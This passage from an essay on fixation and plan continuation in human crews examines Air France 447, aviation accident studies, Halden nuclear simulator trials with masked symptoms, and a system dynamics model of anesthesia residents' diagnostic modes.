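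This reversal could easily mislead a pilot, but it came too late to explain the accident. The BEA judged that recovery was doubtless no longer possible by then, and the crew had not responded to the 54 seconds of accurate warning that came first. The reversal mattered mainly to the captain, who had to make sense of a situation he had not seen develop.

The flight director, a pair of green bars on the main display that guide steering, had earlier given the pilot flying misleading feedback. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed and came back several times. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, they reappeared in a different mode, guiding him to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the change, and the BEA thinks the pilot flying was probably trying to follow the bars.

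The pilot may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The BEA notes that he could have mistaken the air noise and shaking of the stall for signs of excessive speed. Nearly a minute into the stall, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. But he had earlier set full thrust, which makes no sense as a response to excessive speed. He also said, "I don't have control of the plane at all." He seems not to have settled on any diagnosis.

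Startle, poor displays and lack of training explain the pilot's nose-up inputs better than fixation does, though the inputs did persist against available evidence. An altitude alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and the BEA could not rule out that the crew never identified the new sound. The copilots had practiced stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. They had not trained for manual flying at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller.

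The BEA also compared this crew with crews who had lost their airspeed readings in earlier incidents. Those crews had tended to treat the stall warning as spurious too, so the BEA expected that others could fail to react as this crew did. By the neutral observer standard, that counts against calling the failure fixation. However, the BEA drew its conclusion about the brief warnings just after the autopilot disconnected, not about the 54 seconds of continuous warning that followed.

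The captain was a fresh observer, but he had less information than Kunder, who found a steady and puzzling pair of readings when he reached the control room at Three Mile Island. The stall warning had just stopped, and the copilots could tell the captain only that they had lost control and had "tried everything".

### Crews who continue with the plan

Collections of accidents show a more ordinary pattern, in which crews keep to their original plan when changed conditions suggest that another course might be wiser. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) drew on an NTSB study of 37 accidents to which crew behavior had contributed, and saw this as a common pattern in the 25 where the NTSB had found tactical decision errors. For example, crews continued a landing when they could have broken it off and climbed away. In a later analysis with Davison, they counted 51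 tactical decision errors and classed about three quarters as plan continuation errors, most of them during approach and landing.

Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos studied 19 airline accidents. Plan continuation bias was among the most common themes, according to a Flight Safety Foundation account. The account attributes crews' errors at least as much to the chance combination of task demands, available information and social pressures as to the individual pilots. NASA (2009) lists "snowballing workload" alongside plan continuation bias among the recurring patterns in accidents. The two may have reinforced each other at Kegworth, where radio calls and checklists interrupted the captain's only attempt at a review, and the approach he had chosen left little time for another.

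Orasanu and Martin offer four possible reasons why crews continue:

- Conditions often worsen gradually and the cues are ambiguous. This also makes it hard for a pilot to justify the cost of diverting.
- Pilots may underestimate a risk that they have taken before without harm.
- Arriving on time or saving fuel can conflict with safety.
- Under stress, pilots may not think through where the plan is leading.

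These are hypotheses drawn from accident reports, and some of them describe something other than fixation. A crew may know that the weather has deteriorated and decide to take the risk. This differs from Kegworth, where the pilots did not know that they had shut down the wrong engine. Plan continuation overlaps with fixation when the crew's assessment of the situation is out of date, or when they persist without seriously reconsidering.

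Accident reports often don't show whether a crew continued because they misjudged the weather or because they accepted the danger. On 10 June 2024 a Dornier 228 flying visually in marginal weather entered conditions that required flight by instruments. It hit high ground near its destination in Malawi, killing all nine people aboard. SKYbrary's *Continuation Bias* attributes the crash to a decision to continue at low height, which the crew could have made for either reason. Rosser (2025), in *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, looks for part of the explanation in pilots' attitudes. He too works from accidents and incidents, which cannot show whether pilots with those attitudes continue more often than other pilots.

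### Missing crews

The 37 accidents leave out nearly all crews who revised their plan in time, as well as those who continued and landed safely. The figure of 25 is therefore not a measure of how often pilots make such errors, or of how dangerous the errors usually are. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 crews meet worsening weather on approach. Half turn away, half continue, and one in a thousand of those who continue crashes. Investigators would find plan continuation in all five accidents, but would have no record of the 4,995 crews who made the same choice and landed, or of the 5,000 who turned away. Even if the cues were equally clear to all 10,000 crews, the five reports could make it look as though only an unusually stubborn crew would have continued.

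Orasanu and Martin recognize part of this problem. Their cases came from accident reports, where the bad outcome signaled that someone had made an error, and they leave open whether anyone can identify such errors without a bad outcome. They also raise hindsight bias, and suggest tracing the same cues and decisions through incident reports, where the flight usually ended safely. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, used NASA's database of such reports because crews' misreadings of an aircraft's state are rare and impossible to observe directly. Incident reports widen the sample, but crews can't report mistakes they never discover.

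Another approach is to record every flight that meets the same hazard. Rhoda and Pawlak did this in 1999 with airliners near thunderstorms, and found that pilots were more likely to fly into a storm when they were following another aircraft. Their data included pilots who went around the weather, so they could compare them with those who flew in. But flight tracks cannot show whether the pilots who went in had misjudged the storm or had reasonably taken the aircraft ahead as evidence that the route was safe.

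## Simulator studies of nuclear crews with hidden symptoms

A full-scale simulator lets researchers record crews that don't appear in accident reports, and change one instrument while keeping the rest of the control room the same.

An unusually large study of this kind took place in autumn 2006 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators, all from the same nuclear plant, each spent three days at its simulator. Each crew had a shift supervisor, a reactor operator who read out the emergency procedures, and an assistant who carried out most of the actions. The study was meant to test methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), which engineers use to estimate how often operators will fail at a task. Its detailed records of what the crews did are also some of the best evidence on how crews respond to hidden symptoms.

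### A ruptured tube with and without its alarms

The simulated plant was the same general type as Three Mile Island and had three steam generators, in which coolant flows through thin tubes. If a tube breaks, radioactive coolant leaks into the steam side, which normally isn't radioactive, and radioactivity can escape from there into the air. The crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and close it off before it overfills, because overfilling could force a relief valve open or break a steam line.

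Crews normally recognize a ruptured steam generator tube by radiation alarms on the steam side. The water level also rises in the damaged steam generator, while pressure falls in the reactor's coolant system. Step 19 of the first emergency procedure is a radiation check, and a positive result sends the crew to the procedure for a ruptured tube. The crews practiced this event twice a year.

In the plain version of the scenario, the 14 crews had 20 minutes from the rupture to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. One crew failed, taking 21:29 (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011, *International HRA Empirical Study*). Another took 21:52, but the researchers did not count this as a failure because the crew had first correctly followed a new procedure for small leaks. All 14 crews reached the tube-rupture procedure through step 19 (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009, *International HRA Empirical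 Study*).

In the other version, a steam line broke at almost the same moment as the tube. Valves automatically shut the steam lines, as designed, so the detectors there could no longer measure any radiation. The researchers also disabled the remaining radiation indications on the steam side. The steam line break, the automatic valve closure and the disabled instruments all masked the rupture. The crews had 25 minutes this time, but seven of the 14 took longer, and the slowest needed 45 minutes and 27 seconds.

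The count of seven failures depends heavily on the time limit the researchers chose. Two crews met it with less than 25 seconds to spare, and a limit of 30 minutes would have left only three failures. The crews' times are stronger evidence. The average rose from about 16 minutes to about 27 with the symptoms hidden, and all 14 crews were slower. If hiding the symptoms had made no difference, so that each crew was as likely to be faster as slower, the chance of this would be 1 in 16,384. The crews were slower even though the steam-line break saved them time by shutting the reactor down at once, which they usually took a few minutes to do themselves in the plain version.

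All 14 crews eventually found the rupture. Lois and colleagues report that 11 moved to the right procedure because of the water level, two because they found a radiation reading despite the failures, and one because of its general knowledge of the plant. For nine of the 14, no step in the procedures directed or confirmed the move.

Most of the slow crews don't seem to have been fixated. Many had noticed the rising level, and Lois and colleagues infer that these crews had already diagnosed the tube rupture, because they were searching for a permitted route to the procedure for it. The missing radiation confused them because it seemed to contradict the diagnosis. In one crew, the reactor operator suggested the right procedure but the supervisor favored another, and they spent several minutes in unstructured meetings before the supervisor gave way.

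Two slow crews came closer to fixation. One, which took 32:08, decided early that the trouble was a break on the steam side and attributed the rising level to a broken feedwater pipe. It appears to have ruled out a ruptured tube twice because there was no radiation. Lois and colleagues saw "evidence of confirmation bias" in how this crew read its instruments.

The other crew tried to shut the steam lines, although the automatic valves had already done so at the start. Soon afterwards, a field operator reported that steam in the turbine building was clearing. Pressure in the coolant system was also rising. The crew concluded that they had isolated a break on the steam side. They were right about the break, but the tube was still leaking. As at Kegworth, an action that had done nothing useful seemed to have worked.

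The fastest crew, which finished in 19:59, also considered the innocent explanation that feedwater was raising the level, and tested it by shutting off all feedwater to that steam generator. If the level keeps rising after that, the water must be coming from somewhere else, most likely the reactor.

### How much a silent alarm should count

Without the radiation alarm, even a crew that reasoned perfectly would be slow to recognize a rupture. An invented example shows how much the alarm helps.

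Suppose that 10,000 incidents begin in a similar way and that 500 of them involve a ruptured tube. The water level in one steam generator rises noticeably in 90% of the ruptures and in 20% of the other incidents, where uneven feedwater can cause it. A working radiation alarm sounds in 96% of the ruptures and 1% of the other incidents, whatever the water level does. An operator who sees the level rising could then be in one of three positions:

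| Radiation alarm | Ruptures | Other incidents | Probability of a rupture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, and sounding | 432 | 19 | 96% |
| Known to be out of action | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| Believed to be working, and silent | 18 | 1,881 | 1% |

The same result follows from Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds of a rupture by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is a rupture, divided by its probability if there isn't. The odds start at 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. The rising level multiplies them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), and a sounding alarm multiplies them by another 96. An alarm that isn't working multiplies them by 1, because its silence is equally likely with or without a rupture.

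In the second position, a perfect reasoner would think a rupture possible but unlikely and would look for more evidence, so an operator who hesitates there is not fixating. Masking has removed the most informative evidence, and the operator cannot bring the probability back to 96% using what remains.

The fall from 19% to 1% comes instead from treating the lack of a signal from a detector that cannot respond as a negative result. The Halden crews seem to have done this. Most of them, and perhaps all, overlooked that closed steam lines keep radiation from the detectors. They could have worked this out from what they knew about the plant, so this looks like inert knowledge. But they had no way of knowing that the researchers had disabled the other radiation indications.

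The mistake also reduces the effect of later evidence. Suppose an operator now shuts off the feedwater, as the fastest crew did, and the level keeps rising, and suppose this happens in 95% of ruptures and 2% of other incidents. An operator who had disregarded the detector would raise the probability of a rupture from 19% to 92%. One who had trusted its silence would raise it from 1% to only 31%, and would still think a rupture less likely than not.

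### A leaking valve that read "closed"

Later in the version with hidden symptoms, most crews opened a relief valve on the pressurizer to lower the coolant system's pressure, and then closed it. The valve did not shut completely and let through about 6% of its full flow. Its indicator read "closed" for seven crews, much as the lamp at Three Mile Island had suggested in 1979, and "open" for the other seven. The researchers gave the crews five minutes to order the block valve shut.

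All seven crews with the "open" reading met the limit. Five took 30 seconds or less, and the slowest took 2:58. None of the seven crews with the "closed" reading met it. The fastest gave the order at 5:53, three others took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never gave it.

If the reading had made no difference and the researchers had divided the crews at random, the chance of all seven failures falling in the "closed" group would be 1 in 3,432. A difference in skill is also an unlikely explanation, because five of the seven crews who had been too slow to isolate the ruptured tube were in the "open" group. The group that did well with the valve had, if anything, done worse earlier.

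This result is much better evidence of masking than of fixation. Bye and colleagues report that crews could see few signs of the leak in the first five minutes. Emergency injection was still pumping water into the coolant system and made up for the leak, so the pressure was usually steady or rising slightly when crews checked it. An alarm on the drain tank, which always sounds when operators use the relief valve, had already cleared. Operators would have had to check the tank deliberately to find out that it was still filling, and no step at that point required this if the pressure seemed acceptable.

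The crews had one weak opportunity to revise their assessment. The pressure should have recovered quickly once the valve had shut, but it barely rose. The crews attributed this to the ongoing cooling, which was reasonable because cooling lowers the pressure. Two of the seven skipped the pressure check that came directly after closing the valve. A more suspicious crew might have found the leak in time, but carrying on for five minutes with a plausible explanation and an instrument that supported it hardly meets either criterion for fixation.

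The crews then stopped most of the injection, as the procedure required. Without it the leak made the pressure fall, which gave them better evidence of the problem. From this point the seven crews differed widely in their responses. Two of the crews that never closed the block valve still recognized fairly early that the system was losing coolant and moved to a suitable procedure, so they did better than their failure to close the valve suggests.

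Another crew's coolant came too close to boiling about seven minutes into the leak. The reactor operator proposed restarting the injection, as the procedure called for. The supervisor thought the crew just hadn't cooled the system enough, and did not restart the injection. The supervisor also passed over the temperature downstream of the relief valve, the full drain tank and the rising pressurizer level. The crew understood the fault only about 30 minutes into the leak. A further crew relied on the "closed" reading and still hadn't recognized the leak when the simulation ended, some 40 minutes after it began.

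Those last two crews can fairly be called fixated. In both cases, masking first led the crew to a wrong belief, which they kept after the evidence contradicted it. A study that stopped at the five-minute limit would have counted all seven crews as the same kind of failure.

### False readings and a competing task

The Halden crews also faced a total loss of the feedwater that keeps the steam generators from boiling dry. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final report on the project, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), gives results for ten crews. If the crew cannot restore feedwater, its last resort is to release hot coolant through the relief valves while pumping in cold water. The procedure called for this once the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%.

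In the plain version, all ten crews started in time. In the other version, two of the three level readings were false and never fell to 12%, and seven crews didn't start until the steam generators were empty. Of the three that started in time, two did so because the pressure had reached a separate limit, which happened only because of how they had handled the plant earlier. The third was the only crew to work out in time that the readings were false, and its reactor operator had to persuade the supervisor.

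In this scenario, masking occurred together with something like cognitive lock-up. The procedure also required the crews to try to restore feedwater with a different set of pumps. This was hard work, and the crews could not know that the scenario made it impossible. Two of the seven late crews suspected the level readings but kept working on the pumps; in one of these crews, the operators had doubts but the supervisor disagreed. Two others had graphs of the levels on display but were too absorbed in the pumps to think about them. The remaining three looked only at the current values, which did not show that two of the levels had stopped falling for no apparent reason.

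The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the false readings or the competing task had more influence, because the two always occurred together. Separating their effects would require one version with false readings and no pumps to restore, and another with true readings and the pumps to restore. The seven late crews all started emergency cooling within 25 minutes of the steam generators emptying. By then the false readings were flat lines at different levels, which made the instrument failure easier to see.

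### Where the procedure gives no answer

After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants came to rely on detailed written procedures for emergencies. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined whether following the steps was enough, which would make a correct diagnosis much less important. They studied up to 11 American crews from each of two plants in training simulators, recording 38 runs of two kinds of emergency: a leak of reactor coolant into a connected system and a loss of the means of removing heat. In a number of cases, the procedures did not fully cover the situation. To handle these cases, crews had to work out for themselves what was wrong and plan a response based on that.

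Bye and colleagues found similar problems at Halden, where the procedures came from the same family. For example, a crew could satisfy the wording of a step without achieving its purpose. The check after closing the relief valve was meant to reveal a leak, but a crew that saw the pressure creep upwards could truthfully answer that it was increasing and move on. Another step, meant to catch a steam generator whose level the crew could not control, required them to keep the level between 10% and 50%. Crews who found it within that range carried on, even though it was still rising. Only two of the 14 crews moved to the tube-rupture procedure at around that step, relying on their own knowledge.

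In such cases, following the procedure can help sustain a wrong diagnosis, because each completed step looks like confirmation. One Halden crew, however, correctly concluded about 15 minutes after the relief valve began to leak that the system was losing coolant. The supervisor later decided to change procedures, but waited until the plant had deteriorated enough to meet the written condition. The crew persisted with a course of action after the reason for it had gone, rather than fixating on a wrong diagnosis.

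Training crews to depart from procedures whenever they have doubts would also be risky. In the hidden version, two of the four crews that were slow to cool the reactor lost time because they had forgotten that the steam lines were shut and tried a method that needed them open. A crew following its own theory can make similar mistakes. In the hard scenarios, crews had to follow the steps while checking whether the plant was responding as the steps assumed.

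Later Halden research supports this. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) summarizes a study in which Braarud and Johansson rated each crew's "team cognition", which included thinking beyond the procedure, consulting one another and backing each other up. Crews with high ratings diagnosed complex scenarios faster, but not textbook ones. This fits the idea that shared reasoning matters most when the symptoms are unclear. However, the finding is a correlation, and observers who have watched a crew succeed may rate its teamwork more generously.

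### Who notices a wrong diagnosis

David Woods had studied simulated nuclear emergencies much earlier, in *Some Results on Operator Performance in Emergency Events* (1984). According to the psychologist James Reason's account in *Human Error* (1990), Woods analyzed 99 runs in which 23 experienced crews dealt with eight kinds of event. He divided the errors into wrong diagnoses of the plant's state and slips in carrying out a correct intention. The crews noticed about half of their slips but none of their wrong diagnoses, which only people from outside the crew caught. Woods thought fixation was the most common reason the crews missed them.

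Much of the interest in fresh observers as a remedy comes from this finding. A difference in feedback could explain it. An operator who turns the wrong switch soon sees that the plant has not responded as intended, but when an operator acts on a wrong diagnosis, the plant's response may look satisfactory.

The Halden results are less bleak, since all 14 crews found the ruptured tube without outside help. Six of them had first started the wrong procedure, the one for stopping emergency injection. Two of these six found the way out on that procedure's reference page, and the other four went back to the first procedure and repeated the diagnosis.

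Several differences could explain why Woods's crews never corrected themselves. The Halden procedures gave crews repeated chances to reconsider, and the evidence for a ruptured tube became stronger as the water rose. Woods may also have recorded mostly persistent errors, because a crew that considers a wrong diagnosis and drops it a minute later may leave nothing for an observer to record. The absence of self-corrections in his study is therefore good evidence that people rarely detect an established misdiagnosis by themselves, but weaker evidence about how often they go wrong and recover.

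### Realism and small numbers

The Halden operators were experienced. Those who answered the question averaged about 21 years at their plant. But their own control room had conventional panels, and they had eight hours of preparation to get used to the simulator, which used computer screens. Each crew also lacked its usual turbine operator. The researchers thought this made little difference to the tube-rupture scenario, but in the loss of feedwater the other three had to do that operator's work, which left them less time to question the level readings.

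Simulator crews expect trouble, so they are probably more suspicious of their instruments than a crew on an ordinary night shift, and the study may understate how easily a false reading would deceive people at work. But crews in an exercise also have fewer reasons to be careful. A supervisor at a real plant may be slow to order a drastic measure because of the consequences of being wrong, which a simulator cannot reproduce.

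The time limits are another weakness, because some were based on what trainers expected rather than on when the plant would be damaged. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that this can make the definition of failure "somewhat artificial". A crew that took 26 minutes to isolate the ruptured tube failed by the study's standard but did not lose control of the reactor.

The study's samples are large enough to show that the valve indicator had an effect, but too small to show precisely how large it was. At the usual 95% level, seven failures in seven runs are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 59%, and no failures in seven with a rate as high as 41%, so the two ranges do not overlap. The study is nearly useless for estimating how often rare errors occur. Bye points out that when all 14 crews succeed, the result cannot show whether the failure rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

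It is also hard to say which crews are vulnerable. The two slowest crews in the plain tube-rupture scenario both met the limit when the symptoms were hidden, while the crew that then took 45 minutes had been in the faster half in the plain scenario. Bye reports that the researchers expected to identify the causes of each failure easily from the recordings but could not. Poor procedures, gaps in training and a failed sensor often contributed together, and better training might have made up for either the procedures or the sensor. The main exception is the valve indicator, because the researchers changed only that reading and compared crews who otherwise faced the same leak.

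## Simulated anesthesia crises and a model built from them

The fastest Halden crew found the ruptured tube by shutting off the feedwater and watching whether the level kept rising. Anesthetists often have to act to get evidence too, because several faults look alike on the monitors until someone tries a treatment or a test. Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, studied how anesthesia residents (doctors training in the specialty) handled such a problem. She had set out to reduce fixation, but many of the residents showed the opposite failure.

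### Thirty-nine residents and a blocked breathing tube

Each resident took over the anesthetic of a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped and staffed operating room. The mannequin represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Soon the oxygen in her blood began to fall, and it became difficult to ventilate her, or breathe for her through the tube in her airway. Mucus she had breathed out was partly blocking the tube, and too little air got through to keep her alive.

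Asthma, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each have explained the problem at first, though each conflicted with some of the evidence. Treating any of them would bring no lasting improvement, and without the right treatment the patient's heart could stop. Real cases are just as ambiguous. Bohringer and Vo, two physicians commenting on an airway obstruction during neck surgery, list several possible causes, including a blocked or kinked tube, a faulty ventilator, severe bronchospasm (tightened airways, as in asthma) and air trapped around the lung.

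Rudolph recorded what the residents said about their diagnoses, treatments and tests while they worked, and went through the video with them afterwards. From this material she sorted them into four modes of problem solving:

- Stalled residents had trouble forming any diagnosis and did little.
- Fixated residents quickly settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept to it despite contrary cues. They repeated the same treatment step or failed to move on to the next.
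- Vagabonding residents thought of many plausible diagnoses and jumped between them, without taking the treatment of any one far enough to rule it out.
- Adaptive residents formed one or more plausible diagnoses and worked through several steps of the standard treatment for each, which let them rule some out.

Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, give the results for each group. The last three columns are averages per resident.

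| Mode | Residents | Resolved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Different treatment steps per diagnosis | Times they considered their favorite diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Only seven of the 39 residents resolved the problem, and all seven were adaptive. Morrison and his co-authors write that nine diagnosed it correctly, so two may have recognized the blockage without clearing it.

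These figures give little support to the usual advice against fixation, which is to consider more possibilities. The vagabonding residents considered the most diagnoses, and none of them succeeded. The fixated residents considered nearly four diagnoses each, so most of them had alternatives, but they kept returning to the same one. The adaptive residents differed mainly in how far they pursued each idea.

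The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rudolph developed the modes from the same 39 performances that it summarizes. If seven successes had fallen at random among 39 residents, the chance of all seven landing in one particular group of nine would be about 1 in 427,000, but this assumes that she formed the groups without regard to success. A resident who cleared the tube had usually worked through several steps, which is part of what made a resident adaptive. Similarly, residents labeled as jumping between diagnoses would be expected to have considered many of them. A fair test would have other people apply the same categories to new residents without seeing how each case ended.

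Rudolph concluded that the failures came from limits in reflection, communication and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, not from weak technical knowledge. That is plausible, since residents learn about blocked tubes in training. However, a resident may know that mucus can block a tube without knowing how to test for it under pressure, and may abandon that diagnosis simply because they are unsure of the next step.

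The second criterion for fixation, that a cue was available, is also harder to apply in this scenario. No monitor showed the blockage. A resident could find it by trying to pass something down the tube, but until then the decisive cue was only potentially available. Every resident could see that the other treatments had failed, though, and by the tenth time a resident considered a favorite diagnosis, those failures should at least have counted against it.

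### The model, step by step

Morrison and his co-authors built a system dynamics model to find out whether a single mechanism could produce all of these modes. Such a model represents a process as quantities that build up or run down over time and affect one another. The simulated doctor always has a leading diagnosis and one alternative. Time is in minutes, and every quantity below except the three time constants runs from 0 to 1.

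The doctor begins by acting. Let A be the share of the treatment and test steps for the leading diagnosis that the doctor has completed, and a the time needed to take steps, set at 8 minutes. The expression dA/dt means the rate at which A changes per minute:

dA/dt = (1 − A) / a

The doctor gets through the steps quickly at first and then more slowly, completing about 63% of them in the first eight minutes.

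These steps produce cues. C is the plausibility that the available cues would support by themselves. S is the plausibility the diagnosis had when it became the leading one, and D is its accuracy, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

C = S + A(D − S)

In the model, the doctor learns nothing before acting, because A is 0 and the cues only match the starting belief. As the doctor completes more steps, C moves towards 1 if the diagnosis is correct and towards 0 if it is wrong.

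The doctor does not take the cues at face value. P is the plausibility of the leading diagnosis in the doctor's own judgment, and W is the weight the doctor gives to cues:

W = (1 − P)^k

The exponent k sets how strongly belief reduces openness to evidence. For example, if P is 0.8, the weight is 0.79 when k is 0.15, 0.45 when k is 0.5, and 0.20 when k is 1. Earlier studies had found that people become less open to contrary evidence as a diagnosis seems more plausible, but they had not established the exact form of the relationship, so the modelers chose this formula themselves.

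The doctor then combines the cues with existing belief. N is the plausibility that results from this interpretation, and u is the time needed to update, set at 2 minutes:

N = C × W + (1 − W)

dP/dt = (N − P) / u

The term (1 − W) makes the diagnosis self-confirming. Any weight the doctor does not give to the cues goes to full confidence in the diagnosis, as if the missing evidence had all been favorable. A higher P lowers W, which raises N, which raises P again.

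Meanwhile an alternative diagnosis gains ground. Q is its plausibility, which starts at 0, and c is the time needed to cultivate it, set at 4 minutes:

dQ/dt = E × (1 − Q) / c, where E = min(1, 2 − 2P)

E is the effect of the current diagnosis on the search for others. It stays at 1 while P is 0.5 or less and shrinks towards 0 as the doctor becomes certain. When Q exceeds P, the alternative becomes the leading diagnosis, and its plausibility at that point becomes the new S. A and Q reset to 0, and the doctor starts again with a new set of steps and a new alternative.

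### One case at three settings

In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses the doctor considers are wrong, the fourth is correct and all later ones are wrong. The first diagnosis starts with a plausibility of 0.5. Morrison and his co-authors plot 25 minutes of each run. The times and values that follow come from solving their equations.

With k at 0.5, the doctor is adaptive. At the start, W is 0.71 and N is 0.65, so the doctor becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis before learning anything about it. Its plausibility peaks at 0.58 after just under three minutes. By then the doctor has completed about 29% of the steps, and the evidence from them begins to outweigh the self-confirmation. The alternative becomes more plausible at about four minutes. The doctor drops the second diagnosis at about nine minutes and the third at about 15. The fourth is correct, so the cues and the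 self-confirmation both raise its plausibility, to 0.96 by the end of the run.

Now suppose that k is 1 and everything else stays the same. The equations for P then reduce to:

dP/dt = C(1 − P) / u

Neither C nor (1 − P) can be negative, so P can never fall. Even cues that fully contradict the diagnosis only stop P from rising. The doctor's confidence in the first, wrong diagnosis reaches 0.93 by 25 minutes, and the correct diagnosis does not overtake it during the run. This is how the model represents fixation. Because Q keeps rising slowly, the correct diagnosis would take the lead at about 50 minutes if the run continued, but that would be too late for a patient short of oxygen.

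With k at 0.15, the doctor pays close attention to evidence and does worse than the adaptive doctor. The first three diagnoses last only about two and a half minutes each. The correct diagnosis takes the lead about seven and a half minutes into the run, earlier than in the adaptive case. Its plausibility rises, but the doctor has taken few steps and has little evidence for it. At about 12 minutes the next alternative overtakes it, and the doctor abandons the correct diagnosis while its plausibility is 0.64 and still rising. After that, the doctor goes from one wrong diagnosis to another.

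| Value of k | First diagnosis (wrong) | Fourth diagnosis (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (vagabonding) | Dropped after about 2.5 minutes | Leads from about 7.5 minutes, dropped at about 12 |
| 0.5 (adaptive) | Dropped after about 4 minutes | Leads from about 15 minutes and stays |
| 1 (fixated) | Still leading at 25 minutes | Never leads |

The model only partly matches the residents. Its adaptive run goes through four diagnoses, close to the real average of five. But the model's fixated doctor has a single leading diagnosis throughout, whereas the fixated residents considered nearly four on average. They seem to have looked at other explanations and gone back to their favorite. The model cannot reproduce this because a diagnosis that loses the lead never regains it.

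The result also depends heavily on setting k = 1, the only value at which contrary evidence cannot reduce belief. At any lower value, a wrong diagnosis would eventually lose all its plausibility if the doctor kept acting, even if no alternative took over. The simulation therefore shows what happens if a doctor interprets evidence this way, but it gives no independent reason to think that the 11 fixated residents did.

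### How much self-confirmation a doctor needs

Surprisingly, a tendency normally regarded as a bias helped the simulated doctor succeed. The doctor needs to keep a new diagnosis for a while, because the evidence for it comes only from acting on it, and acting takes time. A doctor who switches too readily gives up correct diagnoses along with wrong ones. Morrison and his co-authors warn that successful training against fixation may make vagabonding more common. They expect the risk to be greatest when stakes and urgency are high, information is slow to arrive, and many explanations are plausible.

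In their 2008 abstract, they call this self-reinforcing process "essential" for adaptive problem solving. They published a revised version in 2009 and changed the word to "helpful" in its abstract, which is reprinted in *From the Archives*. "Helpful" is more accurate, because acting quickly can replace self-confirmation. Morrison and his co-authors kept k at the vagabonding value of 0.15 and varied the time needed to take steps from one minute to 16. Cutting the time from eight minutes to four was enough for the correct diagnosis to survive. At one minute, it survived even with k at 0, when the doctor gave full weight to the cues and there was no self-confirmation.

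The need for self-confirmation also depends on the assumption that the alternative becomes more plausible (Q rises) simply because time is passing and the patient is no better. The doctor has run no tests for the alternative, so a correct diagnosis with slowly growing support has to compete with one that gains plausibility without any. Real doctors may well think like this when a patient is deteriorating. But a doctor who remembered that nobody had yet tested either diagnosis could stay with the first for a few minutes without becoming more confident in it. Deciding to finish a test before changing course could serve the same purpose as the bias.

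Morrison and his co-authors adjusted the model until it resembled the behavior Rudolph had observed, so the resemblance does not test it. They acknowledge that the data can settle little, because there are too few of them and too many possible ways to model the task. In several hundred more simulations, the main results held when the correct diagnosis came earlier or later, when two diagnoses were correct, and when the wrong ones were partly right. The results therefore do not depend on one sequence of diagnoses, but all the simulations share the same basic assumptions.

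Other settings can also cause fixation, including one that makes the doctor slow to think of alternatives. If k stays at its adaptive value of 0.5 but alternatives take ten times as long to develop, the doctor keeps the first wrong diagnosis for about 14 minutes, roughly three and a half times as long as before. By the end, its plausibility has fallen to 0.28, so the doctor no longer believes it but has nothing better, whereas the doctor with k at 1 is almost certain of it.

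An observer who recorded only treatments could not tell these two doctors apart. It would help to ask how confident they were, or to offer another explanation, which the doubtful doctor should accept more readily than the confident one. The doubtful doctor more closely resembles the people De Keyser and Woods describe, who repeat an action while aware that nothing is working. The confident doctor is closer to Logsdail's anesthetist, whose certainty held back his colleagues.

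### Whether a misleading start causes the delay

If early beliefs are self-reinforcing, suggesting a wrong diagnosis to a doctor should delay the right one. *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a South African trial published in December 2025, tested this with almost the same problem as Rudolph's. Each of 34 doctors who had recently passed a diploma in anesthesia took over a simulated patient whose breathing tube became blocked by a mucus plug. The researchers randomly gave half the doctors a handover describing a previously healthy patient and the other half one describing a poorly controlled asthmatic. The examiners did not know which handover a doctor had received or what the study was about.

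The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, which was also the longest time the trial could record. The patient's oxygen began to fall at 120 seconds, and the simulation ended at 360 seconds if the doctor had not solved the problem. At least nine of the 17 doctors in each group therefore had not announced the diagnosis before time ran out. The equal medians are weak evidence that the handover made no difference, because the trial could not have detected it if the asthma story would have delayed those doctors by another five minutes.

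Suppose the misleading handover raises the first diagnosis's starting plausibility in the model from 0.5 to 0.7, with k at 0.5. The simulated doctor then keeps that diagnosis for about seven and a half minutes instead of four. A four-minute cutoff would hide almost all of that difference. The model's timing comes from a longer scenario, so the exact figures may not carry over.

The trial was also too small. The researchers planned for 17 doctors in each group to detect a 15-second difference, which would be enough only if the standard deviation of the doctors' times were no more than about 15 seconds. The middle half of the times covered 45 seconds in the neutral group and 78 in the asthma group, even though the cutoff capped the slowest times. The effect on diagnosis is also uncertain. Twelve of the 17 doctors with the neutral handover considered the correct diagnosis at some point, compared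 with nine of the 17 who heard about asthma. The difference is 18 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points in favor of the asthma group to 50 points in favor of the neutral group.

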